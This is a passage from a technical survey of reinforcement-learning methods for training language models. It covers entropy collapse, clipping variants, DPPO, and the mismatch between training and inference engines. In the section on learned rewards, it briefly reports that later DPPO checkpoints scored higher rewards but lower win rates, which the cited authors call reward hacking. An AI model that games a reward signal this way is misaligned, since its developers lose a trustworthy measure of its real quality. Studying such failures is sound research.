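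Iterative DPO on the model's own answers, with the reference replaced each round, has α = 1 and s = 1, the least stable combination in this analysis. A right-or-wrong verifier makes it safer, because the verifier's judgements can't form a cycle and all correct answers tie. In theory, the two correct solutions to the clip problem would keep their four-to-one ratio. But if a limited sample of pairs favours one of them by chance, the next round starts from the shifted ratio, and with α = 1 nothing in the objective restores the original one.

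## Entropy collapse in GRPO, and the change to the clipping range

PPO and GRPO clip probability ratios to keep each update small. In 2025, teams training models on math problems with checkable answers found that the usual clipping range also contributes to the policy's entropy falling towards zero. The best-known remedy raises the upper limit of the range, so that a sampled token can gain more probability before clipping takes effect.

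### The raised upper limit

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Alibaba's open base model Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics. Their first run reached 30% on AIME 2024, short of the 47% that DeepSeek had reported with the same base model. Entropy fell quickly, and the sixteen answers sampled for a problem were sometimes nearly identical. Such answers usually get the same reward, so they give GRPO little training signal.

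DAPO attributes entropy collapse to the upper clipping limit. With ε = 0.2, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 only to 0.012 before clipping removes the gradient that raises it. For a token at 0.9 the limit would be 1.08, so training can raise it to 0.999 without clipping. No token that starts above about 0.83 can reach the upper limit. In DAPO's runs, the tokens that did reach it had an average probability below 0.2.

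Their remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. A token with probability 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 instead of 0.012, and the difference builds up over many batches. If every batch pushed the token exactly to the limit, it would reach a probability of one half in 22 batches under the old limit and 16 under the new one. The team left the lower limit at 0.8 because reducing it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens almost to zero.

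With Clip-Higher, entropy no longer collapsed. The effect on accuracy was modest. The team added its changes one after another:

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + Clip-Higher | 38% |
| + graded penalty for overlong answers | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + use only problems with both right and wrong answers | 50% |

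Clip-Higher accounts for two of the twenty points, or about half a problem on a thirty-problem contest. Its contribution might have differed if the team had added it first or last. The team had also dropped the KL penalty, arguing that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started.

### Entropy and accuracy as a trade

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, argued that models buy accuracy with entropy. They fitted their training runs with

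R = −a × exp(H) + b

where R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the run. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a and training has nothing left to spend.

Cui and colleagues trained eleven models from four families with no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. The formula fits these numbers well. If entropy started at 0.6 nats, for example, a 73% fall should bring 79% of the gain available before entropy reaches zero.

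But entropy falls and accuracy rises during almost any successful run, so a curve relating the two doesn't show that the loss of entropy causes the gain in accuracy. The paper's own remedies are evidence against a fixed relation between them. One kept entropy more than ten times as high as plain GRPO did and also gave better accuracy. With the same a and b, higher entropy would have meant lower accuracy.

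Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested this more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and held its entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of an ordinary run, which had risen sharply and then levelled off as entropy collapsed. The formula may describe training without intervention, but its ceiling doesn't limit a run that controls entropy.

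### Which updates lower entropy

The second part of Cui and colleagues' work explains why entropy falls. For a small policy-gradient step at one position, *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives the change as

ΔH ≈ −η × Cov( log π(a), π(a) × A(a) )

where η is the step size, π(a) the probability of token a, and A(a) its advantage. Entropy falls when the tokens that training pushes up are mostly ones the model already favours.

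We can check this on the first choice in the clip problem. The reference policy halves 48 with probability 0.70, doubles it with probability 0.20 and multiplies it by 1.5 with probability 0.10, and the advantages are 0.07, −0.5 and 0.5. One step with η = 1 changes the probabilities to 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10. The covariance formula predicts an entropy drop of 0.024 nats, and the measured drop is 0.025, from 0.802 to 0.777. Most of the probability that doubling loses goes to halving, which was already the most likely option.

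Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, sort the possible updates into four kinds:

| Sampled token | Training pushes it up | Training pushes it down |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Rare | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

They prove that these effects cancel on average if a token's advantage is unrelated to how likely the token was. With real rewards they don't cancel, because a competent model tends to be right when it is confident. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between likelihood and advantage stayed mostly positive throughout training. The narrowing also reinforces itself, because the model samples fewer of the rare tokens that could widen the distribution again.

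This complicates Rao and colleagues' claim that rare winning answers lead to narrow reasoning. When training first reinforces a rare correct step, the policy becomes more varied. It narrows if training keeps reinforcing that step after it has become common, or if training mainly reinforces steps that were common from the start.

Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies that act on the small share of tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov drops the gradient for some of them, and KL-Cov penalises them for moving away from the old policy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of an open-source training library, gives their results:

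| Method | 7B, average of seven benchmarks | 32B, average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% | 21.8% | 84.2% |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8% | 47.2% | 35.6% | 77.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% | 32.3% | 87.0% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% | 36.8% | 84.6% |

Here Clip-Higher gained almost 14 points on AIME 2024 with the 32-billion-parameter model but lost 7 on MATH-500. With the 7-billion-parameter model it lost 3 points on AIME 2024, so whether it improves accuracy depends on the model and the test. The two covariance methods did better on average at both sizes.

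### CISPO and the words "However" and "Wait"

The upper limit caused problems for the company MiniMax when it trained a 456-billion-parameter model, as *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes. The base model rarely wrote words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark the point where a model questions its own reasoning and tries another route. When one appeared in a successful answer, the first of the batch's sixteen updates could raise its probability past the limit, and clipping could then exclude it from the other fifteen. The company found that raising the upper limit, as in DAPO, was less effective in this setting.

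Its alternative, CISPO (clipped importance-sampling-weight policy optimisation), clips the weight on a token's gradient and keeps the gradient itself. For each sampled token it maximises

stop( clip(r) ) × A × log π(token)

where r is the probability ratio, A the advantage, and "stop" means that the optimiser treats the clipped ratio as a constant. Suppose the first update raises "Wait" from 0.010 to 0.015, a ratio of 1.5. With an upper limit of 1.28, PPO gives the word no further push. CISPO with the same limit goes on pushing it up, with a weight of 1.28 in place of 1.5. MiniMax tuned only the upper limit on the weight and in effect set no lower one.

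On Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO beat both GRPO and DAPO on AIME 2024 after the same number of steps, and it matched DAPO's result in half as many. But CISPO gives up PPO's check on how far repeated updates can move a token's probability, because it caps only the strength of each update. MiniMax describes this as abandoning the trust region, and CISPO runs collapsed in later tests by Qi and colleagues.

### What each limit does under random rewards

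The DAPO team's explanation covers only the upper clipping limit. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) works out the effect of both the upper and lower limits by making the rewards random. If a reward is unrelated to the answer and falls above average as often as below, the updates that raise and lower answers' probabilities cancel to first order, so any steady drift in entropy has to come from clipping.

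The argument depends on how concentrated a language model's token probabilities are. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, a single token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training, and at 92% after 360 steps. If one token has a probability of 0.98 and another has 0.02, an update that moves 0.01 from the first to the second gives the first a ratio of 0.99 and the second a ratio of 1.5. The tokens that leave the clipping range are therefore nearly always low-probability tokens.

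The upper limit stops training from pushing up rare tokens that have already risen, and those pushes would have raised entropy. The lower limit stops training from pushing down rare tokens that have already fallen, which would have lowered it. For one simplified kind of update, the result is

ΔH ≈ c × [ p_low × (S_low − H) − p_high × (S_high − H) ]

Here c is a positive constant, p_low is the probability that a sampled token lies below the range, and S_low is the average of −log π over such tokens. The other pair is defined the same way for tokens above the range. Entropy H is the average of −log π over all tokens, so both differences are positive whenever the clipped tokens are rarer than average. Park and colleagues prove that this holds, with high probability, if one token is dominant enough. In a randomly initialised model, which gives tokens almost equal probability, clipping produced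 no such bias and entropy stayed roughly constant.

When both clipping limits are set at 0.2, the upper limit has a larger effect on entropy than the lower one, and entropy falls. This may be partly because the range isn't symmetric on a log scale. A token leaves it once its log probability has risen by 0.18 nats or fallen by 0.22.

The proof assumes that each position has its own parameters, which isn't true of a real network. Park and colleagues therefore tested the result on a Qwen model. They gave it one ordinary update with real rewards, copied the model and its optimiser state, and made the next update with neither limit, one of them, or both. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats in that update and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006, whether or not the other was active.

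They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times under each of three settings. The first two columns of results are averages over four mathematics benchmarks, with the standard deviation across runs:

| Clipping | Pass@32 | Accuracy | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5% ± 2.7 | 38.0% ± 1.0 | 75.6% ± 2.0 |
| No lower limit | 50.2% ± 4.7 | 35.6% ± 1.8 | 69.3% ± 12.5 |
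| No upper limit | 58.5% ± 2.6 | 38.2% ± 3.1 | 71.8% ± 11.0 |

Without the upper limit, the model solved more problems at least once in 32 tries, but its average accuracy hardly changed. Removing either limit also made the MATH500 results far less consistent. The standard deviation across three runs was 11 or 12 points, which suggests that at least one run in each group went badly wrong.

Clipping is one of several causes of entropy collapse, since real rewards also lower entropy. Removing the upper clipping limit made entropy rise when rewards were random, but only slowed its fall when they were real.

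Jin and colleagues found that entropy moved in the same directions with real rewards. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 increased entropy, while reducing the lower limit to 0.72 produced the worst collapse. With no clipping, entropy ended between the default and Clip-Higher, as expected if Clip-Higher benefits from keeping the lower limit. The unclipped model also had the second-best average accuracy of the clipping settings tested, so clipping wasn't needed for stability when each batch was used for only a few updates.

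With more updates per batch, entropy fell faster under the default clipping range and rose faster under Clip-Higher. The extra updates also raised the training reward, but accuracy on held-out mathematics improved by less than a point and pass@64 fell, a sign of overfitting.

### When clipping was what held a run together

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also trained models on coin-flip rewards. The entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, although clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They attribute the rise to a smaller, second-order effect. For a choice between two options, random updates tend to lower entropy if the likelier option has less than about 82% of the probability, and to raise it if that option has more, as it does in most of a language model's choices.

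Chen and colleagues also trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek's reasoning, without clipping. The model gained 11 points on MATH500 in the first 100 steps, reaching 76.6%. At about step 150, however, its gradients exploded and it lost much of its accuracy. The same model also improved with clipping, and they conclude that clipping mainly serves to keep optimisation stable by enforcing a local trust region.

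This accuracy collapse fits the trust-region account better than most of the cases so far, because the gradients exploded after the restraint was removed. Entropy collapse in GRPO is a different problem, because the policy can drift towards deterministic output over many batches even when every update is small.

### Low entropy isn't always harmful

Changes in entropy don't reliably predict changes in accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy sometimes improved as entropy rose and sometimes as it fell. A strong model on easy problems already puts most of its probability on correct answers, so becoming more certain does little harm. A weaker model on hard problems may become certain of a wrong answer. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME problems with random rewards, its accuracy fluctuated without improving, while two stronger models improved.

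Jin and colleagues correlated entropy with accuracy during training on mathematics. The correlation was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, so the model scored higher there when its entropy was lower. It was +0.63 on a test of following instructions, +0.42 on AIME 2024, and close to zero on the other mathematics benchmarks. The programming result may only mean that the model got better at programming during the same weeks of training that its entropy fell. Even so, that result and the GTPO runs described earlier, which gained accuracy with entropy near zero, count against treating low entropy as a sign of failure.

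Jin and colleagues also found that a model trained on about 600 problems performed comparably to one trained on 17,000, even though smaller training sets led to lower entropy. Lower entropy did worsen overconfidence. GRPO raised the probabilities of both correct and incorrect answers and narrowed the gap between them, and this effect was stronger in runs with lower entropy.

Entropy also doesn't measure one kind of damage, in which a model loses some of its ways of solving a problem while its accuracy stays the same.

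### Why an entropy bonus is hard to tune

An older remedy, standard in games and robotics, is to add α times the entropy to the training objective, which rewards the policy for staying uncertain. In language models this can fail because if α is too small, it has no effect on the collapse, and if it's too large, entropy rises sharply, as Jin and colleagues note.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, attribute this to the size of the vocabulary and the length of the answers. A video game may offer ten actions, many of them harmless, but a language model chooses among about 150,000 tokens, nearly all of which would make nonsense of the sentence. The bonus spreads probability over all of them. If 0.1% of the probability at each position goes to nonsensical tokens, a 512-token answer has a 60% chance of containing none, and a 4,096-token answer has less than a 2% chance. This calculation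 overstates the damage, since models can often recover from an odd word, but it shows why length matters.

Their experiments with PPO and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model show the pattern. On Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the bonus with α = 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 points when answers could have 32 tokens and by 64 points when they could have 512. Plain PPO scored 64.1% at the longer limit, so accuracy with the bonus was close to zero. With α = 0.001, the bonus made little difference in the main comparison, which also included a 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model lost 0.4 points on mathematics and 0.9 on Countdown, while the larger one gained 0.1 and 0.2. On mathematics, small bonuses helped when answers could have at most 512 tokens, but every bonus hurt when the limit was 4,096.

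One way to address the tuning problem is to adjust α during training. In the run that held entropy at its initial level, Jin and colleagues applied the bonus only when entropy fell below a threshold, and raised or lowered α after each step.

Huang and colleagues instead restrict the bonus to plausible tokens. Their method, trust region entropy, rewards uncertainty only within the smallest set of tokens that together hold 99% of the probability. Their "trust region" is a set of tokens at one position, whereas in TRPO it is a set of policies. At 7 billion parameters, the method raised accuracy from 72.4% to 75.3% on Countdown and from 73.5% to 74.3% on mathematics. KL-Cov reached 73.4% on Countdown and 73.8% on mathematics.

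### Right-or-wrong rewards and a preference model

Huang and colleagues also compared rule-based rewards with a learned reward model. They tracked the average probability of the model's most likely next token while PPO trained the small Qwen model on three tasks. On mathematics and Countdown, where a rule marked answers right or wrong, this probability quickly approached 0.99. On general instructions, where a learned reward model scored each answer, it rose more slowly and reached about 0.88.

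They suggest that a strict right-or-wrong reward pushes the policy toward one valid path, while graded preferences allow more variety. But the objective implies the opposite, because a verifier gives all correct answers the same reward, while a reward model ranks them. These runs had no KL penalty, so the optimal policy under a reward model would always give the top-scoring answer.

The tasks differ in other ways that could explain the result. A sentence of advice can continue in many acceptable ways, while a calculation often leaves few choices for the next symbol. The length limits also differed, at 8,192 tokens for mathematics, 512 for Countdown and 1,024 for instructions. To isolate the effect of the reward, a team would have to train on the same mathematics problems twice, once with a verifier and once with a reward model.

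### Remedies in late 2026

Researchers have increasingly moved from one fixed clipping range to methods that target particular tokens or respond to changes in entropy. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) criticises earlier methods for changing the clipping threshold without a systematic account of how it regulates entropy. Luo and colleagues point out that Clip-Higher also has almost no effect when a team makes so few updates per batch that ratios stay near 1.

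Luo and colleagues' method, STARE, gives extra weight to the rarest tokens in successful answers while average entropy is below a target, then returns to ordinary GRPO once entropy recovers. According to their analysis, a small change in weight is enough to reverse the trend in entropy. They trained 7-billion-parameter models for more than 5,000 steps and 32-billion-parameter models for more than 1,500 without entropy collapsing, and beat DAPO by 4–8% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests.

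MiniMax adapted CISPO for its next models, keeping an upper limit on the weights and a lower limit of zero (*The MiniMax-M2 Series*, 2026). *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO reached the best long-run performance among recent algorithms.

*What Broke & Why*, a practical guide from November 2026, recommends Clip-Cov over a general entropy bonus or a looser clipping range when a model stops exploring. But Clip-Cov doesn't hold entropy at a chosen level. In one series of runs without it, entropy stayed up while accuracy rose and fell repeatedly. In another series with Clip-Cov, the model did well in early evaluations, but then its response length collapsed.

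## DPPO: collapse when the probability ratio misses large shifts

Raising PPO's upper limit gives rare tokens more room to grow, but PPO still measures every change by a token's probability ratio. Qi and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure for language models, because the ratio can be enormous when almost no probability has moved and close to 1 when a lot has. Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO) instead limits how much probability moves. It trained stably in tests where other methods collapsed, but this may not be because it catches shifts that the ratio misses. Ordinary clipping could also have blocked the most damaging updates.

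### A ratio as a sample of one

At each position in an answer, the total variation between the current and behaviour policies is half the average of |r − 1| over tokens drawn from the behaviour policy, where r is the probability ratio. PPO checks |r − 1| only for the token in the batch, so it in effect estimates that average from a single draw.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and an update lowers the first token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 and raises the second's from 0.01 to 0.20. The total variation is 0.19. The first token is sampled 99% of the time, giving a ratio of 0.81 and a total variation estimate of 0.096. The second is sampled 1% of the time, giving a ratio of 20 and an estimate of 9.5, although total variation can never exceed 1. The estimates average out to 0.19 over many samples, but PPO acts on each one separately.

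Whether PPO clips a token therefore depends heavily on how likely the token was initially. In Qi and colleagues' example, a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, far outside the clipping range. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, just inside the range, even though its probability changed by 19 times as much.

Rare tokens come up often enough for this to matter. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that tokens with a probability of 0.01 or less made up 7.8% of the tokens sampled from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

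### Two engines, two sets of probabilities

In practice, the ratio has another problem, called the training–inference mismatch. Most teams sample answers with one program, the inference engine, and compute gradients with another, the training engine. The two give slightly different probabilities for the same token even with identical weights.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) traces the mismatch mainly to rounding. In BF16, the 16-bit number format that most teams use, the next number that can be represented after 1 is about 1.008. The inference engine writes an answer one token at a time, while the training engine processes the whole answer at once, so they round at different points and the differences build up along the answer.

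The ratio on a sampled token therefore has two parts, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, write as

log r = [log π_now − log π_start] + [log π_start − log μ]

Here μ is the inference engine's probability for the token, π_start is the training engine's probability with the same weights, and π_now is the training engine's probability after some updates. The first bracket is the change due to training. The second is the mismatch between the engines, which can make ratios differ from 1 even before the first update on a batch.

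The first bracket grows when answers are sampled from old weights, as in asynchronous training, where the inference engine keeps generating answers while the model is updated. Yang, Shi and colleagues compared two runs that differed only in how often the inference engine received new weights. Accuracy stayed near 30% when the engine received them after every step, but when it received them every eight steps, accuracy peaked near 34% and then fell to about 14% by step 449.

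Engine disagreement distorts the ratio most for rare tokens. If one engine gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the other 0.0002, the ratio is 2, but the difference is only 0.0001. PPO may then clip the token because of a rounding error.

### What DPPO blocks

DPPO gives each sampled token a weight of 1 or 0. The weight is 0, which removes the token's gradient, only if both of these hold:

- The divergence between the training policy and the behaviour policy at that position is greater than a threshold δ.
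- The update would push the token's probability further from its starting value. That means raising a token that has already risen, or lowering one that has already fallen.

As in PPO, updates that correct an earlier overshoot keep their full gradient.

Computing the divergence exactly requires storing the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, which takes too much memory. The simplest version of DPPO groups the vocabulary into two outcomes, the sampled token and all other tokens. Total variation is then |π(a) − μ(a)|, the change in the sampled token's probability. Qi and colleagues also use a two-outcome KL divergence.

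These figures can be too low but never too high because, like PPO's ratios, they leave out any shifts in probability among the other tokens. Another version of DPPO separately tracks the 20 most likely tokens, which together held more than 99% of the probability in one run. It performed about the same as the two-outcome version, so leaving out these shifts seems to matter little in practice.

The table shows how far a token's probability can move within one batch before each method stops updating it in that direction, using a ratio range of 0.8 to 1.28 for PPO and δ = 0.15 for DPPO.

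| Starting probability | PPO | DPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 to 0.00013 | 0 to 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.013 | 0 to 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.64 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.84 to 1 |

DPPO's limit is stricter than PPO's lower limit only for tokens whose initial probability is above 0.75. For rare tokens, it is so loose that one batch could raise a token's probability 1,500-fold. Rao and colleagues attribute the danger to learning answers that the model almost never gives. If fast growth from a low probability were dangerous in itself, DPPO should be less stable than PPO.

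### Training on 1,460 solvable problems

Qi and colleagues compared the methods on a test from the 2025 precision study. The earlier team sampled 40 answers to each problem in the MATH dataset from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and kept the 1,460 problems that the model solved in 20% to 80% of attempts. A sound method should be able to reach nearly 100% accuracy on these problems during training. The test measures whether training is stable, not whether the model improves on new problems.

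Qi and colleagues trained on batches of 64 problems with eight answers each, taking four gradient steps per batch. They used BF16 to bring out any instability.

| Method | What limits the update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with ratio weights | Nothing | Collapsed |
| CISPO | Nothing, but ratio weights stop at 3 | Collapsed sooner |
| MiniRL | Clipping, measured from recomputed probabilities | Collapsed |
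| DPPO | Divergence from the inference engine's probabilities | Close to full reward |
| DPPO, changed | Divergence from recomputed probabilities | Collapsed |

In the runs that collapsed, the gap between the two engines grew first. Qi, Liu and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2025 and suggested using it as an early warning.

The last row is the most informative because it changes only one thing. Many teams run each batch through the training engine before the first update and measure the ratio from those recomputed probabilities. This removes the disagreement between the engines from the ratio, so clipping can't respond to it. If the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the training engine gives it 0.3 with the same weights, the ratio measured from the recomputed value starts at 1, which hides the disagreement. But measured from the inference engine's value, the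 ratio is 0.33, and both PPO and DPPO would block updates that lower the token's probability further. Skipping the recomputation also reduces training compute by about a quarter.

*Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) describes an extreme case. In one asynchronous GRPO run, the trainer took only one step on each batch and recomputed the probabilities just before it, so the ratio was always exactly 1 and clipping never took effect. Reward peaked at 0.665 on step 3 and fell to 0.237 by step 6.

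### The few updates that did the damage

To find the cause of the collapse, Qi and colleagues started from the unrestricted policy gradient and added the smallest restriction that would stabilise it. They did not restrict updates on correct answers, which they considered usually safe. For answers with a negative advantage, they blocked an update only if the token's probability had fallen at least 0.5 below the inference engine's value.

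That prevented the collapse, although such tokens never made up more than about 0.5% of updates. Blocking only probability falls of 0.8 or more didn't prevent it, and neither did a limit of 0.5 measured from recomputed probabilities. Since the successful restriction changed nothing else, this is strong evidence that these few updates were necessary for the collapse, at least in this model and number format.

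The experiment supports using a trust region and measuring it from the inference engine's probabilities, but it is weaker evidence for replacing the ratio. A token's probability can't start above 1, so a fall of 0.5 or more leaves a ratio of 0.5 or less. PPO's lower limit of 0.8 would therefore have blocked the updates that caused this collapse, provided the trainer measured the ratio from the inference engine's probabilities.

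Qi and colleagues suggest that punishing a token to which the model gives a high probability can damage what it has learned. But the training engine may not have given these tokens a high probability. A limit measured from recomputed probabilities counts only the change due to training. That limit failed, so much of the 0.5 gap probably came from disagreement between the engines. Qi, Liu and colleagues had found that before a collapse, one engine could give a token a probability near 1 while the other gave it a probability near 0.

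### Larger models

Qi and colleagues next trained on about 13,000 competition problems in five settings. Four used 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts Qwen models, in which a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks. The fifth used an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. Every method computed its ratio or divergence relative to the inference engine's probabilities.

DPPO learned faster in all five settings than GRPO with a raised upper limit, and it finished with better results. GRPO collapsed on the 30-billion-parameter model that had already been trained for reasoning. CISPO collapsed suddenly on the base model of the same size, and its AIME 2025 scores declined gradually on the 8-billion-parameter model.

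Here too, stricter treatment of common tokens can't explain DPPO's advantage. The total-variation version used δ = 0.2 in four of the five settings. That threshold allows the paper's own example, a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, which is a change of 0.19. It allows every fall that PPO's lower limit allows, since those are at most 20% of a token's probability and so never more than 0.2. In a separate test, changing δ from 0.10 to 0.20 made little difference.

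The freedom that DPPO gives rare tokens is a better explanation, and another experiment supports it. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and removed clipping only for tokens that started below 0.1. It learned much faster. They then removed one limit at a time for these tokens:

- Without the upper limit, entropy stayed high but learning was hardly any faster.
- Without the lower limit, the model learned much faster at first, but then entropy collapsed and reward dropped.
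- Without either limit, learning was both fast and stable.

This fits the previous section's account of clipping, where the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. It may also explain why GRPO's entropy rose too high in all five large settings. With a raised upper limit and the usual lower one, rare tokens can gain probability in correct answers more easily than they can lose it in wrong ones.

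### Learned rewards

DPPO also raised the score from a learned reward model faster than GRPO did. Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on the UltraFeedback prompts and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Reward at step 150 | Reward at step 450 | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 59.4% |
| GRPO | 36.7 | 45.2 | 77.1% |
| DPPO | 51.3 | 70.3 | 80.9% |

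The DPPO win rate comes from the checkpoint at step 150. Later checkpoints had higher rewards but lower win rates, which Qi and colleagues identify as reward hacking.

### Higher precision

In 2025, Qi, Liu and colleagues had proposed the simpler remedy of switching from BF16 to FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 uses three more for precision and three fewer for range. In FP16, the next number after 1 is about 1.001. The switch made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

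On the same 1,460 problems in BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another before collapsing. Only one of the corrected versions stayed stable, learning slowly and reaching 95%. In FP16, a plain policy gradient with no clipping reached 99%, and the differences between methods almost disappeared.

In another experiment, which isolates the mismatch even better, they still trained in BF16 but ran the inference engine in 32-bit precision. The collapse disappeared, though sampling took nearly three times as long.

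The two papers share several authors, but the 2025 paper calls precision the root cause, while the 2026 paper calls a trust region essential even at tiny learning rates. The second claim is too general, because training without a trust region worked once the engines agreed in FP16. On these problems, training seems to have collapsed only when the mismatch was large and nothing limited its effect.

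FP16 isn't always an option, because its narrow range may cause overflow in very large models, and some teams use 8-bit formats for speed, which makes the mismatch larger. Higher precision also doesn't correct for samples generated with old weights. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an asynchronous mixture-of-experts run in BF16 that keeps GRPO's usual clipping and adds a separate mask based on the ratio between the two engines' probabilities.

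### Router replay

In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny rounding difference can make the router choose a different expert, which sends the token through different weights. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced rollout routing replay (R3). The inference engine records which experts it used for each token, and the training engine uses the same ones. The training engine still computes how much each expert contributes, so the router can keep learning.

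Evidence is mixed on whether stable training requires R3, though many researchers believe it does. In Qi and colleagues' runs, DPPO without R3 beat GRPO and CISPO with it, and adding R3 improved DPPO further. *Relax* (2026) reports that R3 reduced the mismatch by about 38% on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, but reward followed the same path with and without it, so the extra mismatch was evidently harmless in that run. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), the documentation of a training system, R3 may also have little effect in asynchronous training, which has many other sources of mismatch.

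### Sequence-level ratios

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) blames the token ratios themselves. In a mixture-of-experts model, they can fluctuate so much that they stop being useful. The paper's method, GSPO, replaces them with one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

s = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T)^(1/T)

GSPO clips s and so keeps or drops the answer as a unit. Its developers say that this makes replaying the router's choices unnecessary.

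GSPO averages changes over the whole answer, whereas DPPO looks more closely at single tokens. If one token's probability in a 1,000-token answer falls from 0.99 to 0.01 and the rest stay the same, GSPO's averaged ratio s is still 0.995. GSPO therefore needs a far narrower clipping range than PPO to register a harmful change at one position. *HISPO* (2026) likewise criticises GSPO for treating a whole chain of reasoning as one unit.

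GSPO also doesn't use the inference engine's probabilities, which should make it unstable according to Qi and colleagues. But in the 2025 BF16 test, it trained for longer than GRPO with a token-level correction for the mismatch. In one of the two frameworks, GSPO's gradients became undefined after 1,200 steps.

Its benefit may come more from clipping whole answers than from its sequence-level weights. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed those weights but kept the clipping on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and the learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped.

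### Whether others have reproduced DPPO's gains

Two follow-up studies by overlapping teams also found DPPO stable. In *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model using 8-bit numbers, only for sampling in one setup and for both sampling and training in the other. GRPO with a raised upper limit collapsed in both setups, while DPPO did not.

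Both studies also claim to improve on DPPO. Zhou and colleagues point out that DPPO still uses the sampled token's ratio to decide whether an update moves the policy further from where it started. Lowering one token's probability raises others, so an update can reduce the overall divergence even when the sampled token moves away from its starting value. Their method instead predicts the change in overall divergence. In a typical batch, the two tests disagreed on only about 82 of the 1,435 tokens outside the trust region, but accuracy was higher with their method in all four settings.

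Yao and colleagues object that DPPO drops a token's gradient abruptly at the threshold and never pulls the token back. Their method, DRPO, multiplies the gradient by

1 − |π(a) − μ(a)|/δ

when an update leads away from the behaviour policy, so the push shrinks to zero at the threshold and reverses beyond it. DRPO matched or beat DPPO in all six settings they tried. They credit the pull back towards the trust region, but they report a threshold of 12.5 for DRPO. If that is the δ in this formula, the factor can never fall below 0.92, because a probability can't change by more than 1, and the push never reverses.

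Some of their runs with no trust region did very well, but accuracy dropped in three of the six settings, including from 25% to 17% on a 4-billion-parameter model. So a trust region isn't always needed, but leaving it out is risky.

The best independent test comes from *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, by a team at Tsinghua University and ByteDance. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model with each method and averaged its accuracy over four math and four programming benchmarks.

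| Method | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.2% | 28.3% |
| GRPO, ratios from 0.8 to 1.2 | 27.7% | 52.4% |
| CISPO | 30.5% | 51.3% |
| DAPO, raised upper limit | 34.6% | 54.3% |
| GSPO | 35.1% | 53.7% |
| DPPO | 39.0% | 53.8% |
| The team's best method | 41.5% | 59.7% |

DAPO is the fairest comparison here because Qi and colleagues had compared DPPO with GRPO using a raised upper limit. DPPO scored 4.4 points higher than DAPO on mathematics and half a point lower on programming. The choice of threshold matters about as much. Another of the team's variants, which is mathematically the same as DPPO with δ doubled, scored 36.3% on mathematics and 54.9% on programming.

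The team's best method restricts rare tokens even less than DPPO does. By its formula, a token with a starting probability of 0.1 can rise to about 0.9 within one batch, whereas DPPO with δ = 0.2 stops raising it at 0.3. The method's lead on both kinds of task is further evidence that much of the gain comes from letting the probabilities of rare tokens change more.

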